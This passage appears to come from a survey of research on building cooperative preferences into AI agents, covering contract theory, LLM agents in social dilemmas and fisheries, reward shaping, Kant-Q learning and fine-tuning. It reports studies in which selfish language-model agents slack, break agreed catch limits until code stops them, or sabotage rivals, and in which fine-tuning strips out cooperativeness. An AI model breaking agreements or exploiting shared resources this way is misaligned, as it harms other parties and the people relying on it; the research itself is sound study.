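The theorem covers only settings where, under every permitted contract, there is some chance that no best outcome is an equilibrium. Huang and colleagues call this assumption strict incontractibility, and a loss of welfare follows almost immediately from it.

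An incontractible cell does not guarantee strict incontractibility. Suppose a double booking were worth 4 to an owner with two groups of diners and only 1 to a hoarder. A fee of 2 would then deter only the hoarders, even though the platform still could not tell them apart. Anyone who applies the theorem therefore has to show that no permitted contract can sort the cases in a similar way. Huang and colleagues show this for two kinds of setting. In one, an agent can defect without leaving evidence the contract could use. The same reasoning applies to the hidden-effort example.

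In the other setting, the contract can depend on the defection, but its penalties and rewards are too small to prevent it. An agent will defect if it gains more from defecting than the largest difference the contract can make to its payoff. This setting fits open systems well, because an agent that can easily take a new identity loses little from any fine.

Contracts can avoid the theorem's result by making payments depend on outcomes. A restaurant that cannot tell why someone booked can still charge for an unused table. A no-show fee above 2 would deter hoarders and cost the two groups of diners nothing. In the example with two firms, a contract that could depend on the total payoff might charge each agent 1 whenever the total fell below 5.33. An agent that slacked would then get 2 instead of 2.67. Huang and colleagues accept that their result does not hold if payments can be unlimited and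 depend on the right outcome, but they consider it unrealistic to assume that everything is contractible. Tewolde and colleagues note that such payments can take agents' final payoffs outside the original game's range. Somebody would also have to observe the total and collect the charge, and the agent that worked hard would have to pay too.

The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole made a more general objection in 1999. If the parties can foresee their possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate, they can write a contract about payoffs without describing the situations that lead to them. Huang and colleagues reply that other economists have disputed these conditions, particularly the commitment not to renegotiate.

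Prosocial agents can close the gap only if they know enough to identify the best outcome. An assistant that doesn't know whether its user has two groups of diners won't find out by caring about other people. In a one-sided case like this, the theorem helps only if the agent knows something that the contract's author does not.

A large λ also does not ensure that agents reach the best outcome, because that outcome may be only one of several equilibria. In the jointly provided service described earlier, every quality level shared by all agents remains an equilibrium among altruists, including the worst. Huang and colleagues prove that with a large enough λ, every agent prefers the best outcome to any worse equilibrium, but an agent may still be unable to reach that outcome alone. They also prove that adding λ never destabilises an equilibrium that was already the best outcome.

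### Contracts between pairs of agents

Huang and colleagues tested five models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. In 27,000 one-shot games, two agents running the same model played either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt. In a Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives both agents their highest payoff and is an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, because an agent that cooperates alone does badly. The prompts described AI-safety scenarios, such as two companies deciding how strictly to police misuse of their models, and listed the payoffs. Some agents were instructed to maximise their own payoff, some to maximise the group's, and some received neither instruction.

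Some pairs played without a contract. Others negotiated one in ordinary language, knowing that nobody would enforce it. In the remaining games, GPT-5.4 turned the agreement into a program that could fine an agent, transfer payoffs or override a choice. Half of all the games had hidden effort, which contracts could not mention. The table shows the percentage of hidden-effort games in which the pair reached the highest possible social welfare, averaged over the five models.

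| Game and instruction | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced code contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, none | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, prosocial | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Stag Hunt, selfish | 15.1 | 16.7 | 32.1 |
| Stag Hunt, none | 28.1 | 94.4 | 82.4 |
| Stag Hunt, prosocial | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.7 |

Huang and colleagues report a gap between prosocial and selfish agents of 60 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 68 in the Stag Hunt when contracts were enforced but effort was hidden. These figures differ slightly from the averages above. Without hidden effort, the gap was 16 points in both games and not statistically significant. The theory predicts this pattern. With hidden effort, the contracts got selfish agents to cooperate in 82% of Prisoner's Dilemmas and 98% of Stag Hunts, but the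 agents often slacked.

The score counts only exact optima, so these gaps do not measure how much welfare the selfish agents lost. In the two-firm example, a pair with one hard worker and one slacker would score zero despite achieving 97% of the best possible welfare. In the Stag Hunts with hidden effort, the theoretical loss at the best selfish equilibrium is just as small, even with no contract. The agents' payoffs give a better idea of the loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish agents under code contracts earned 63% as much as prosocial agents without a contract, and in the Stag Hunt they earned 87% as much. But these percentages depend on where zero falls on the payoff scale, and some payoffs were negative.

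The results for agents with no instruction about whose payoff to maximise count against the claim that contracts are not enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents reached the best outcome in only 9% of games without a contract but in 89% with one that nobody enforced. They mostly chose to work hard, although no contract could require it. For these models, making an agreement had most of the effect of a prosocial instruction. The prompt may have helped, since the paper's sample prompt for a game with a contract tells the agent to honour its commitment. Under enforced contracts, agents fell far short of prosocial agents only when Huang and colleagues told them to be selfish. Without that instruction, they fell short by 13 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 15 in the Stag Hunt.

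### Contracts in the fishery

Huang and colleagues also ran the GovSim fishery 900 times, varying the number of prosocial agents from none to all five. In the contract conditions, agents could propose and vote on a rule each month, and three votes adopted it. In half of the runs, the remaining fish always doubled. In the others, they multiplied by either 1.5 or 2.5, so no fixed catch limit could be right every month. From a full lake, the group can take 33 tons at the lower rate or 60 at the higher one and still have a full lake the next month.

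Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the group's total catch by 120 tons on average and made the lake last 4.2 months longer. The most a steadily doubling lake can sustain is a total catch of 600 tons. Unenforced contracts added only about 30 tons. Enforced contracts lowered the catch by 28 tons when the lake grew steadily and made no significant difference when growth was random.

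Enforced contracts did badly because the agents wrote poor ones. One group of GPT-4o agents limited everyone to 1.5 tons a month until the lake recovered to 75 tons. Agents renegotiated wasteful contracts in only 12% of the rounds in which they could have improved them. Selfish agents also tried to exceed the agreed limits in 28% of rounds, but the program stopped them.

These failures are not evidence for the theorem. When the fish always double, a limit of 10 tons per agent keeps the lake full, so a good contract was available and the agents failed to write it. The lake with random growth fits the theorem more closely, but there the gain from prosocial agents was 109 tons, no larger than the average over all the runs. Random growth is also a problem for prosocial agents if they cannot predict it. The lake survived all five runs with prosocial GPT-4o agents and enforced contracts, but the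 agents caught very little in three of them.

Belief in enforcement matters as well as enforcement itself. Huang and colleagues gave Grok agents a fixed contract and changed only whether the prompt said it would be enforced. Saying so reduced violations from 27% to 4% in one-shot games and from 85% to 51% in the fishery. They tested only one model this way and consider the result preliminary.

### What the instructions can show

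Huang and colleagues created both kinds of fishing agent by changing one line of the prompt. In an example where the agent caught 10 fish and the others caught 40, the line gave the selfish agent's reward as 10 and the prosocial agent's as 50. The experiment therefore compares λ = 0 with an agent that cares only about the total. It cannot show whether a moderate weight such as 2 would be enough, or how an agent trained to have prosocial preferences would behave if its owner then told it to be selfish. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), which applies the theorem to a simulated marketplace, also describes its prosocial agents as implemented by system prompt.

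The games also involve no conflict over who benefits. In all of them, the outcome with the highest social welfare is also the fairest and the best for each agent, compared with mutual defection. Huang and colleagues note that maximising total welfare can produce unfair results in other settings.

A single selfish agent can cause the fishery to collapse. Suppose four agents each take 10 tons every month and a fifth takes 20. The lake starts at 100 tons and falls to 80 in the second month and 40 in the third, when it can no longer supply the 60 tons the agents want. Huang and colleagues warn that a lone defector gains more than the agents it exploits, and suggest that agents check one another's code for prosocial preferences before working together.

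One defector does less damage in a larger group if each agent's share is small. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a shared resource that works this way. If everyone cooperates, the group takes half the stock, which then grows back completely. Each defector takes twice as much as a cooperator, so a group made up entirely of defectors takes the whole stock at once and it never recovers. Under the paper's growth formula, one permanent defector among 100 agents would leave the stock at about 99% of capacity. A change that made many agents selfish at once, such as an update to a model they all used, would be far more dangerous.

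### How prosocial models are without instructions

Huang and colleagues estimated λ from one-shot games with no hidden effort, no contract and no instruction about whose payoff to maximise. Because a model can choose differently when it plays the same game again, they assumed that the probability of cooperating is

1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

Here d is the extra utility the agent expects from cooperating, which depends on λ and on what the other agent is likely to do. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the option with the higher utility. If β is 0, the agent cooperates half the time whatever the payoffs. Huang and colleagues calculated choice probabilities at which each agent responds to the other in this way, then found the values of λ and β that best fitted the observed choices.

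| Model | Estimated λ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.10 | 3.28 to 10.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.36 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |

Four of the five models were close to selfish, with λ far below the value of 2 that makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A negative weight would have fitted GPT-5.4 Mini better, but the method did not allow one. Despite its high λ, GPT-4o is not a reliable altruist, because its β was only 0.5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the fitted values imply that it would cooperate about 63% of the time, compared with 16% for Gemma. The upper end of GPT-4o's interval for λ is the limit of the search. When Huang and colleagues raised that limit to 20, the interval also extended to 20. They treat GPT-4o's λ of 4.10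 as a lower estimate, since the data cannot separate a very high λ from a lower β.

A fixed λ near zero also does not explain how the same models behaved after making an agreement. When effort is hidden, an agent needs a λ of at least 2 to keep working hard beside a hard-working partner, yet most unprompted agents did so once they had a contract. Their behaviour looks more like reciprocity or promise-keeping than constant altruism or selfishness.

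The method of measurement matters too. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compares two ways of measuring the preferences of Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models first made fifteen sets of simple choices, many about dividing money, and then played three social dilemmas against a scripted partner whose rule they knew. One of the dilemmas involved a shared resource that could collapse.

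In the simple choices, all three models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's, though only an unlimited λ would produce exactly equal weights. In all three games, however, they gave almost no weight to the partner's payoff. Abels and colleagues used the simple choices to predict behaviour in the last round of each game, and consistently underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves. Preferences fitted to one game predicted choices in the other two better than the simple choices did.

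Abels and colleagues try to separate preferences from poor decisions. An agent might contribute little because it does not care about its partner, or because it does not look beyond the current round. They therefore estimated how far ahead each model planned, how much it discounted the future, whether it tended to repeat itself and how often it chose at random. They also tested agents that were instructed what to value. The average estimated weight on the partner's payoff in the games was 0.05 when the instructions gave it no weight and 0.93 when they gave it all the weight. Instructions to care only about the environment worked less consistently, with an estimated weight of 0.99 in a game about avoiding a collective loss and 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

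Small changes in prompt wording can shift such estimates. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tested social dilemma prompts that already contained a default choice. The wording of the default had more effect than the choice of model on how much models followed it, and a trivial rephrasing could move the same model from rarely following it to often doing so. A λ estimated from one prompt may therefore not hold under others.

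### When the resource is scarce

Rules and preferences both work less well when resources are scarce. In Rehm's fishery, where each agent needs 7 tons a month, agents could write binding laws as computer programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted the full year without anyone starving was 75% with laws and 52.5% without, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake's capacity gradually fell until it could supply only 28 of the 35 tons the agents needed, the share was 2.5% with laws and zero without.

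The agents often proposed laws that would have kept the rest of the group alive by expelling someone, but they passed only 1.6% of those whose preview named the person. A shared reserve of 100 tons helped much more, raising the share of successful runs under scarcity to 27.5%, and in most of those runs all five agents stayed in the group. Rehm also had agents vote on a fixed law that removed a member. The share willing to remove themselves ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on one added sentence. An agent prompted to serve its community may therefore give up far more than its builder intended.

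Agents can also drain a shared resource even when this harms them. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the same model share an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each agent had its own battery and instructions to keep its own electricity running. Agents could store energy, contribute to the reserve, draw from it or reduce their demand, but could not communicate. After using their own energy, the four agents together still needed 11 units a round. The reserve grew fastest when half full, by between 9.17 and 13.75 units depending on the condition.

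GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could supply 11 units a round. When it could supply only 10 or 9.17, all three overused it. At 9.17 units, 29 of 30 runs ended with an almost empty reserve, and nearly all the resulting power shortfalls came in the second half. The agents could have avoided this by reducing demand or contributing more of their daytime surplus.

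Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how agents would behave if they planned ahead but cared only about their own electricity. These agents would preserve the reserve if each round counted for 95% as much as the one before, but at 90% they would drain it much as the language models did. Selfishness alone therefore does not explain the models' failure. Limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve recovers and a failure to coordinate could each explain it, and the experiment cannot separate them. If shortsightedness is the cause, a higher λ may not be enough, because an agent that cares about the group's welfare only in the current round will also drain the reserve. More reasoning helped Gemini, whose average shortfall below the reserve's most productive level fell from 46% to 10%, but it made no significant difference to GPT or Grok.

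## How cooperative preferences are trained into agents

After writing down a utility function, a builder still has to get the agent to act on it. Huang and colleagues made their agents prosocial with one line of a prompt, which takes little effort and is easy to undo. A builder can also change the reward an agent learns from, change its learning rule, or fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further on new examples).

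### Changing the reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The reward is usually the agent's own material payoff. To build in a preference, a programmer replaces that payoff with the value of the chosen utility function and leaves the rest of the training unchanged.

In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) trained agents on a weighted sum of their own reward and the rewards of others. They proved that this makes learners more likely to settle on mutual cooperation in a Stag Hunt. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 4, defecting gives 3 whatever the other agent does, and cooperating alone gives 0. A selfish agent cooperates only if it thinks the other is at least 75% likely to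 do so. For an agent that learns from the average of the two rewards, the threshold is 37.5%. If two agents start by choosing at random, selfish learners will therefore drift towards defection and prosocial ones towards cooperation.

In more realistic games, cooperation takes a long series of moves. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion into a reward for five agents in a small grid world. Rewards arrive at different times there, so if they were compared at a single moment, an agent that had just eaten an apple would look better off than one that ate a moment earlier. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

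The experiments used Cleanup, the game of apples and waste described earlier, and Harvest, in which apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. In both games, an agent could give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both.

Aversion to being ahead worked best in Cleanup, where two of the five agents took up regular cleaning. Aversion to being behind did not help there, because fining an idle agent clears no waste. In Harvest, a single agent with a strong aversion to being behind was enough to preserve the apples, because it fined agents that picked too many. The group lost a great deal of reward to these fines.

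The altered reward also made the games easier to learn. Overpicking earns reward at once but does its damage much later, so a learner struggles to connect the damage to the overpicking. The penalty for inequality, however, arrives immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared. They also found that aversion to being ahead worked only when nearly all the agents had it, and they describe such agents as "quite exploitable".

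Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined altruism and fairness in one reward. For two agents it is

U = (s · u^ρ + (1 − s) · v^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where u is what the agent expects to receive in future, v is what the other will receive, and s is the weight on the agent's own share. At ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of ρ make inequality more costly. The experiments used s = 0.3, which gives the other agent more weight than the agent itself. No prosocial weight λ does that.

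If such an agent has ten apples to divide, an equal split is worth 5 to it whether ρ is 1 or 0.2. Giving all ten away is worth 7 at ρ = 1 but only about 1.7 at ρ = 0.2. The fairness term therefore keeps an altruistic agent from giving everything away.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning tool failed half the time. They ran the training ten times for each kind of reward.

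| Reward | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Combined reward over 1,000 steps | Equality (1 = equal rewards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 | 310 | 0.77 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 0 | 180 | 0.06 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 140 | 0.60 |
| Own reward only | 0 | 120 | 0.34 |

The pairs that learned from the average did almost as much cleaning in total as the best pairs, but one agent did all of it while the other ate nearly all the apples. In Harvest, the combined reward was 720 with altruism and fairness, 580 with the average, 490 with selfish agents and 430 with inequity aversion. This comparison is weaker evidence because it used only one random seed.

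These results do not carry over easily to an open system. Wei and colleagues tuned the fairness setting for each game, to 0.2 in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest, but an agent in an open system may not know which game it is playing. They also gave both agents the same preferences, so they did not test what happens when one partner is selfish. They note that their agents tend not to punish free riders. When another agent's reward changes for reasons unrelated to the learner, the change adds noise and slows learning.

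All these rewards also require the agent to know what others receive. A simulation can supply that information, but owners in a real market may keep it private.

### Learning only from matching actions

Bharadwaj and colleagues based the Kant-Q learning algorithm on Roemer's Kantian equilibrium. The algorithm keeps each agent's reward selfish but changes which experiences the agent learns from. It needs no information about other agents' rewards.

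It is a variant of Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimates, one for each action in each state of the game. Each estimate predicts the total future reward from taking that action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an ordinary Q-learner raises its estimate for defecting whenever it exploits a cooperator. A Kant-Q agent ignores that experience. Each step of its training goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the state, which all agents share, and chooses an action. It usually takes the one with the highest estimate and sometimes picks at random.
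2. It receives its own payoff and a single bit of information, which tells it whether every agent took the same action.
3. If they all did, it updates its estimate for that action.
4. If they did not, it leaves the table unchanged.

The update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the payoff, s′ is the next state, γ is how much the next round counts compared with this one, and η is a step size that shrinks as updates accumulate. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state.

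In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, cooperating together forever is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. Defecting together once and then cooperating forever is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. The table never includes the payoff of 5 for exploiting a cooperator, because that payoff arises only when the agents' actions differ. The agents therefore learn to cooperate, as they did in all five of Bharadwaj and colleagues' runs.

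The proof that this works in general relies on all agents having taken the same action on every step that counts toward learning. Each agent therefore learns as if it were the only learner and its action determined everyone else's. The other agents affect how often it updates but not what it learns from each update. For ordinary learners, though, old experience becomes misleading because their partners keep changing.

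A standard theorem about single-agent Q-learning therefore applies. If the agents keep updating the value of every action in every state, with suitably shrinking step sizes, their tables all converge to the same values. The action with the highest value is then the one each agent would most like everyone to take. If two actions tie exactly, the agents may keep choosing differently.

Matching actions can be very rare. In the fishery, agents chose among eight catch sizes and picked at random half the time. If no agent currently favours a particular catch, the chance that all five pick it in the same step is (0.5 / 8)^5, or about one in a million, and training lasted a million steps.

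Bharadwaj and colleagues solved this with shared exploration. Before training, the agents agree on a random seed, a starting number that makes separate copies of a random-number generator produce the same sequence. During training, they all take the same random action at every step without communicating, so every step contributes to training. After training, each agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The table shows tons caught per agent over the year.

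| Learner | 5 agents | 200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 120 | 120 |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 50 | 20 |
| Average catch of all agents, 10% exploration | 113 | 20 |
| Own catch only | 20 | 20 |

With shared exploration, the groups of five and two hundred agents both reached the best common policy and split the catch equally. The number of agents hardly affects how much training is needed, because each agent's table has one entry per catch size however many others are fishing. Learning from the average catch worked almost as well for five agents but failed for two hundred.

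Shared exploration is unsuitable for a real lake. Four of the eight catch sizes would empty a full lake in a month if every agent chose the same one, so the agents have to learn in a simulation that can restart. They also have to agree on the seed, which is simple for copies of one system and harder for agents from different makers. Each agent also needs a truthful report of whether all the actions matched.

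The method also requires a symmetric game, in which all agents have the same actions, the same payoffs and the same view of the state. It cannot solve the game with the lever and the door, where the agents must do different things. It also cannot learn a rule such as "copy the other agent's last move", because under that rule the two agents must act differently after one of them defects alone.

Kant-Q has no defence against a defector. If a trained agent meets one that always defects, it cooperates and gets 0, but it doesn't update its values because the two agents' actions differ. It still values cooperation at 30 and defection at 28, so it will cooperate in every later round, even if training continues. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest testing whether the other agents are Kantian and switching to the best selfish response if they are not, but they have not built such a test.

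### Fine-tuning language models

A language model already has tendencies from its earlier training. Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4o in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, where the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time when it moved first and 98% of the time after its partner had cooperated. People in the same games did so about 30% of the time. GPT-4o's choices also hardly changed with the payoffs, whereas people cooperated more when the payoff for cooperating was higher.

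They then fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o to be self-interested and another to be Kantian, with κ = 0.5. Each copy learned from 400 examples of the sequential game, each with different payoffs. A program calculated the best strategy under the chosen utility function, assuming that the partner would cooperate as often as people do. The training text set out this calculation step by step and ended with the answer. In most of the examples, other motives, such as altruism or inequity aversion, would have led to a different choice.

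After training, the self-interested agent never cooperated as second mover. The Kantian agent cooperated 89% of the time if its partner had cooperated and 6% of the time if its partner had defected. In one version of the game, the 89% fell to 32%. Mutual cooperation in that version gave each agent 45, while defecting on a cooperator gave the defector 90 and the cooperator 10. Each agent was equally likely to move first or second, so if both followed the rule "cooperate first, defect second", they would average 50 instead of 45. A Kantian agent should prefer that rule, so the drop suggests that the model had learned more than a habit of cooperating.

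The training was still far from exact. Lu and colleagues estimated which weights would best explain each agent's choices:

| Weight | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested agent: target | Self-interested agent: estimate | Kantian agent: target | Kantian agent: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian weight (κ) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Aversion to being ahead (β) | 0.61 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 |

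The Kantian agent kept much of GPT-4o's original aversion to being ahead. A β of 0.44 is enough by itself to sustain mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, so the agent's cooperation may come as much from this aversion as from the preference it was trained to have. The self-interested agent always cooperated when it moved first, even though defecting would have earned it more by its own stated expectations. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too many cases where cooperating first was the right answer.

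Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning instead of example answers to train Gemma2-2b, a small open model from Google, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A utilitarian reward gave the model the sum of both players' payoffs. A deontological, or duty-based, reward penalised it for defecting on a partner that had cooperated in the previous round. When the partner has just defected, the deontological reward is the same for either action, whereas the utilitarian reward is still higher for cooperating.

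### How far the training carries over

An agent in an open system will face situations its training did not include. Tennant and colleagues found that some strategies their model learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma carried over to similarly simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these games were too similar to the training game to prove that the model had generalised. It also criticises both this work and that of Lu and colleagues for covering only specific games instead of moral reasoning in general. That criticism applies less to Lu and colleagues, who also tried quite different tasks, though with mixed results.

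In a trust game, one player can hand over money, which grows, and the other decides whether to return some. The Kantian agent returned money 88% of the time. The self-interested agent did so 55% of the time, although self-interest should have led it never to return any. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with 10. The self-interested agent always rejected an offer of 15, although accepting would have earned it more. The Kantian agent always proposed an equal split, although by Lu and colleagues' own analysis a Kantian proposer would offer an unequal one.

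Lu and colleagues also asked the agents about self-driving cars that might have to sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. On a scale of 0 to 100, the self-interested agent rated its willingness to buy such a car at 87.5 if a coworker would be riding in it and 20 if a relative would. The Kantian agent gave about 66 in both cases. They take this as a sign of consistent principles, but GPT-4o gave 71 and 66 without this training, so the experiment is better evidence that self-interest carried over than that Kantian concern did.

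In the last test, two agents repeatedly set prices in a market. The competitive price was 1.47, and the price that maximised the two firms' joint profit was 1.93. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, pairs of untrained GPT-4o agents charged 1.84 on average, self-interested pairs 1.73 and Kantian pairs 1.64. When the prompt encouraged undercutting, Kantian pairs charged 1.44, slightly below the competitive price.

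Lower prices are good for customers, but the Kantian formula predicts higher ones. Each firm earns most if both charge 1.93, so a firm that considered what would happen if its rival acted the same way would raise its price. The trained model may have extended its concern to the customers, or the fine-tuning may have changed its pricing for some other reason. Three runs per prompt are too few to distinguish these explanations.

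### Prompts and written principles

Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect depends on how the model interprets the words. Before fine-tuning GPT-4o, Lu and colleagues described it in its prompt as either self-interested or Kantian, without giving a formula. Both versions still cooperated at high rates, and neither responded to payoffs as its description implied. Huang and colleagues got much larger effects by stating exactly how the agent's reward was calculated, which suggests that a precise objective works better than a character description.

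A model that usually behaves well may stop when the incentives change. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested models in repeated games with a strong moral context, and none behaved morally throughout when doing so conflicted with self-interest. Their behavior was worst in the Prisoner's Dilemma and against opponents that behaved badly. The response to bad opponents may be partly reciprocity, which protects an agent from exploitation. But reciprocity would not explain why, in studies cited in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), models' verdicts on moral dilemmas changed from one sample to the next and with superficial changes in wording.

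A builder can also write a list of principles, often called a constitution, for agents to follow. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) compared several constitutions in a game with six agents in two teams. The agents gathered materials for building projects over 40 turns. Every ten turns, the game eliminated the agent that had contributed least, so an agent could survive by sabotaging others. The score rose with finished work and survival and fell with conflict, up to a maximum of 0.6.

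Kumar and colleagues found that telling agents to be helpful, harmless and honest produced a score of 0.249. A constitution that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote with full knowledge of the game scored 0.332. They then had a language model repeatedly revise constitutions and keep those that scored best. The best one scored 0.556. Its first rule was to deposit needed materials immediately, and it told agents to avoid aggression unless attacked.

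The winning constitution's specific rules helped mainly by making well-meaning agents more efficient. Agents with the vague principles already avoided all conflict, and the same number of agents survived under both constitutions. But they spent 62% of their actions on messages and similar social activity, compared with 0.9% under the winning constitution, and completed 30% of the work instead of 91%. The specific rules also mention materials and deposits, which have no meaning in a fishery, and Kumar and colleagues leave open whether such rules transfer to other environments.

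### Whether the preferences last

An owner can simply delete a prompt or a written constitution. A preference trained into a model is harder to see and to remove, but Lu and colleagues' experiment suggests that removing it still takes little work. GPT-4o's cooperativeness probably came from its general training to be helpful and harmless. After Lu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 400 examples of self-interested reasoning, its rate of cooperating with a cooperator fell from 98% to zero. They used OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning service, so an owner could do the same without a copy of the model.

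The self-interested agent kept some of its old tendency to cooperate. It still cooperated when it moved first and returned money in more than half of the trust games. An owner who wanted a thoroughly selfish agent would need more varied examples, which a program can easily generate once someone has written down the games.

Tennant and colleagues did the reverse, first training a model to play selfishly and then using moral rewards to make it unlearn that strategy. This is encouraging for a builder who starts with a selfish model, but it also shows that later training can override earlier training. Neither experiment tried to make an agent selfish after deliberately training it to prefer cooperation, so it is unknown whether such a preference would resist retraining better than GPT-4o's default did. Lu and colleagues also did not check whether their Kantian agent would stay Kantian after an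 owner fine-tuned it for an unrelated task such as bookkeeping.

A preference can also disappear when an owner switches to a newer model. Lu and colleagues gave the same games to o3-mini and o4-mini, two later OpenAI models trained mainly for reasoning in science and coding. Both models almost never cooperated in the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, even though neither had been fine-tuned towards self-interest.

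## Whether owners would deploy cooperative agents

The main objection to preference design is that nobody can make every owner in an open system choose a cooperative agent. A developer can train cooperative preferences into a model, but the owner decides whether to deploy that model, retrain it or pick another. If selfish agents earn more, owners have a reason to deploy them, and owners who stay with cooperative agents may lose business to those who switch.

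### The agent-design game

Madmon and Tennenholtz model the choice of which agent to deploy as an agent-design game, which owners play before their agents meet. Choosing an agent means picking a model, a prompt, tools and training. An owner's payoff is what it can expect from the agents' interaction, minus the cost of its own agent.

In the bargaining example described earlier, both owners end up with the cheap model, and the second owner adds the price-lookup tool. Comparing each owner's choice with one alternative is enough to show why. The table lists the first owner's payoff first.

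| | Second owner: expensive model, no tool | Second owner: cheap model with tool |
|---|---|---|
| **First owner: expensive model** | 3.91, 4.23 | 2.51, 5.04 |
| **First owner: cheap model** | 4.84, 2.24 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Each owner does better with its cheap option whatever the other picks, but both would do better if they both picked their expensive options than if they both picked their cheap ones. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, although no agent here is selfish or cooperative. The first owner would gain only 0.01 from the better outcome, so it has little reason to help achieve it.

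The same thing happens if owners choose their agents' preferences. Suppose two owners can each deploy a selfish agent or one that always cooperates, and the agents then play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The owners receive the same payoffs as their agents, so each does better by deploying a selfish agent whatever the other deploys, even though both would do better if both deployed cooperative ones. The owners now face the Prisoner's Dilemma that designing the agents' preferences was meant to solve.

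### What a cooperative agent costs its owner

A cooperative agent is built to want something slightly different from what its owner wants. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, offer a way to measure the difference. They study games in which each owner hands its decisions to one agent, and they define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its owner's.
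- Individual capability is how close an agent comes to its best response to the others.
- Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another.
- Collective capability is how far the agents avoid the losses that their selfish incentives would otherwise cause.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish agents have an individual alignment of 1 because each agent's preferences match its owner's exactly. The agents' collective alignment is only 0.08 by the formulas that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments. Giving both agents a prosocial weight of λ = 2 lowers individual alignment to 0.64 and raises collective alignment to 0.57. Because the agents' preferences now differ somewhat from their owners', mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, which gives each owner a payoff of 3 instead of 1.

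In most games, an owner would be right to worry on hearing that an agent is less aligned with its interests. Sourbut and colleagues prove a limit on how far the owners' total payoff can fall short of the best possible, and this limit rises as individual alignment falls. In small random games, they varied one of four measures of alignment and capability at a time and held the others at 0.9. Owners did better on average as any of the four rose, and alignment mattered more than capability. But they leave out how owners respond to one another's choice of agent, and that response is the problem here. An owner whose agent has λ = 2 gets 0 if the other owner switches to a selfish agent.

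### Choosing an agent that others can see

An owner can avoid that result if agents can see one another's preferences. The owner could deploy a conditional agent, which cooperates only with other conditional agents and defects against all others.

| | Other owner: conditional agent | Other owner: selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional agent** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Selfish agent** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

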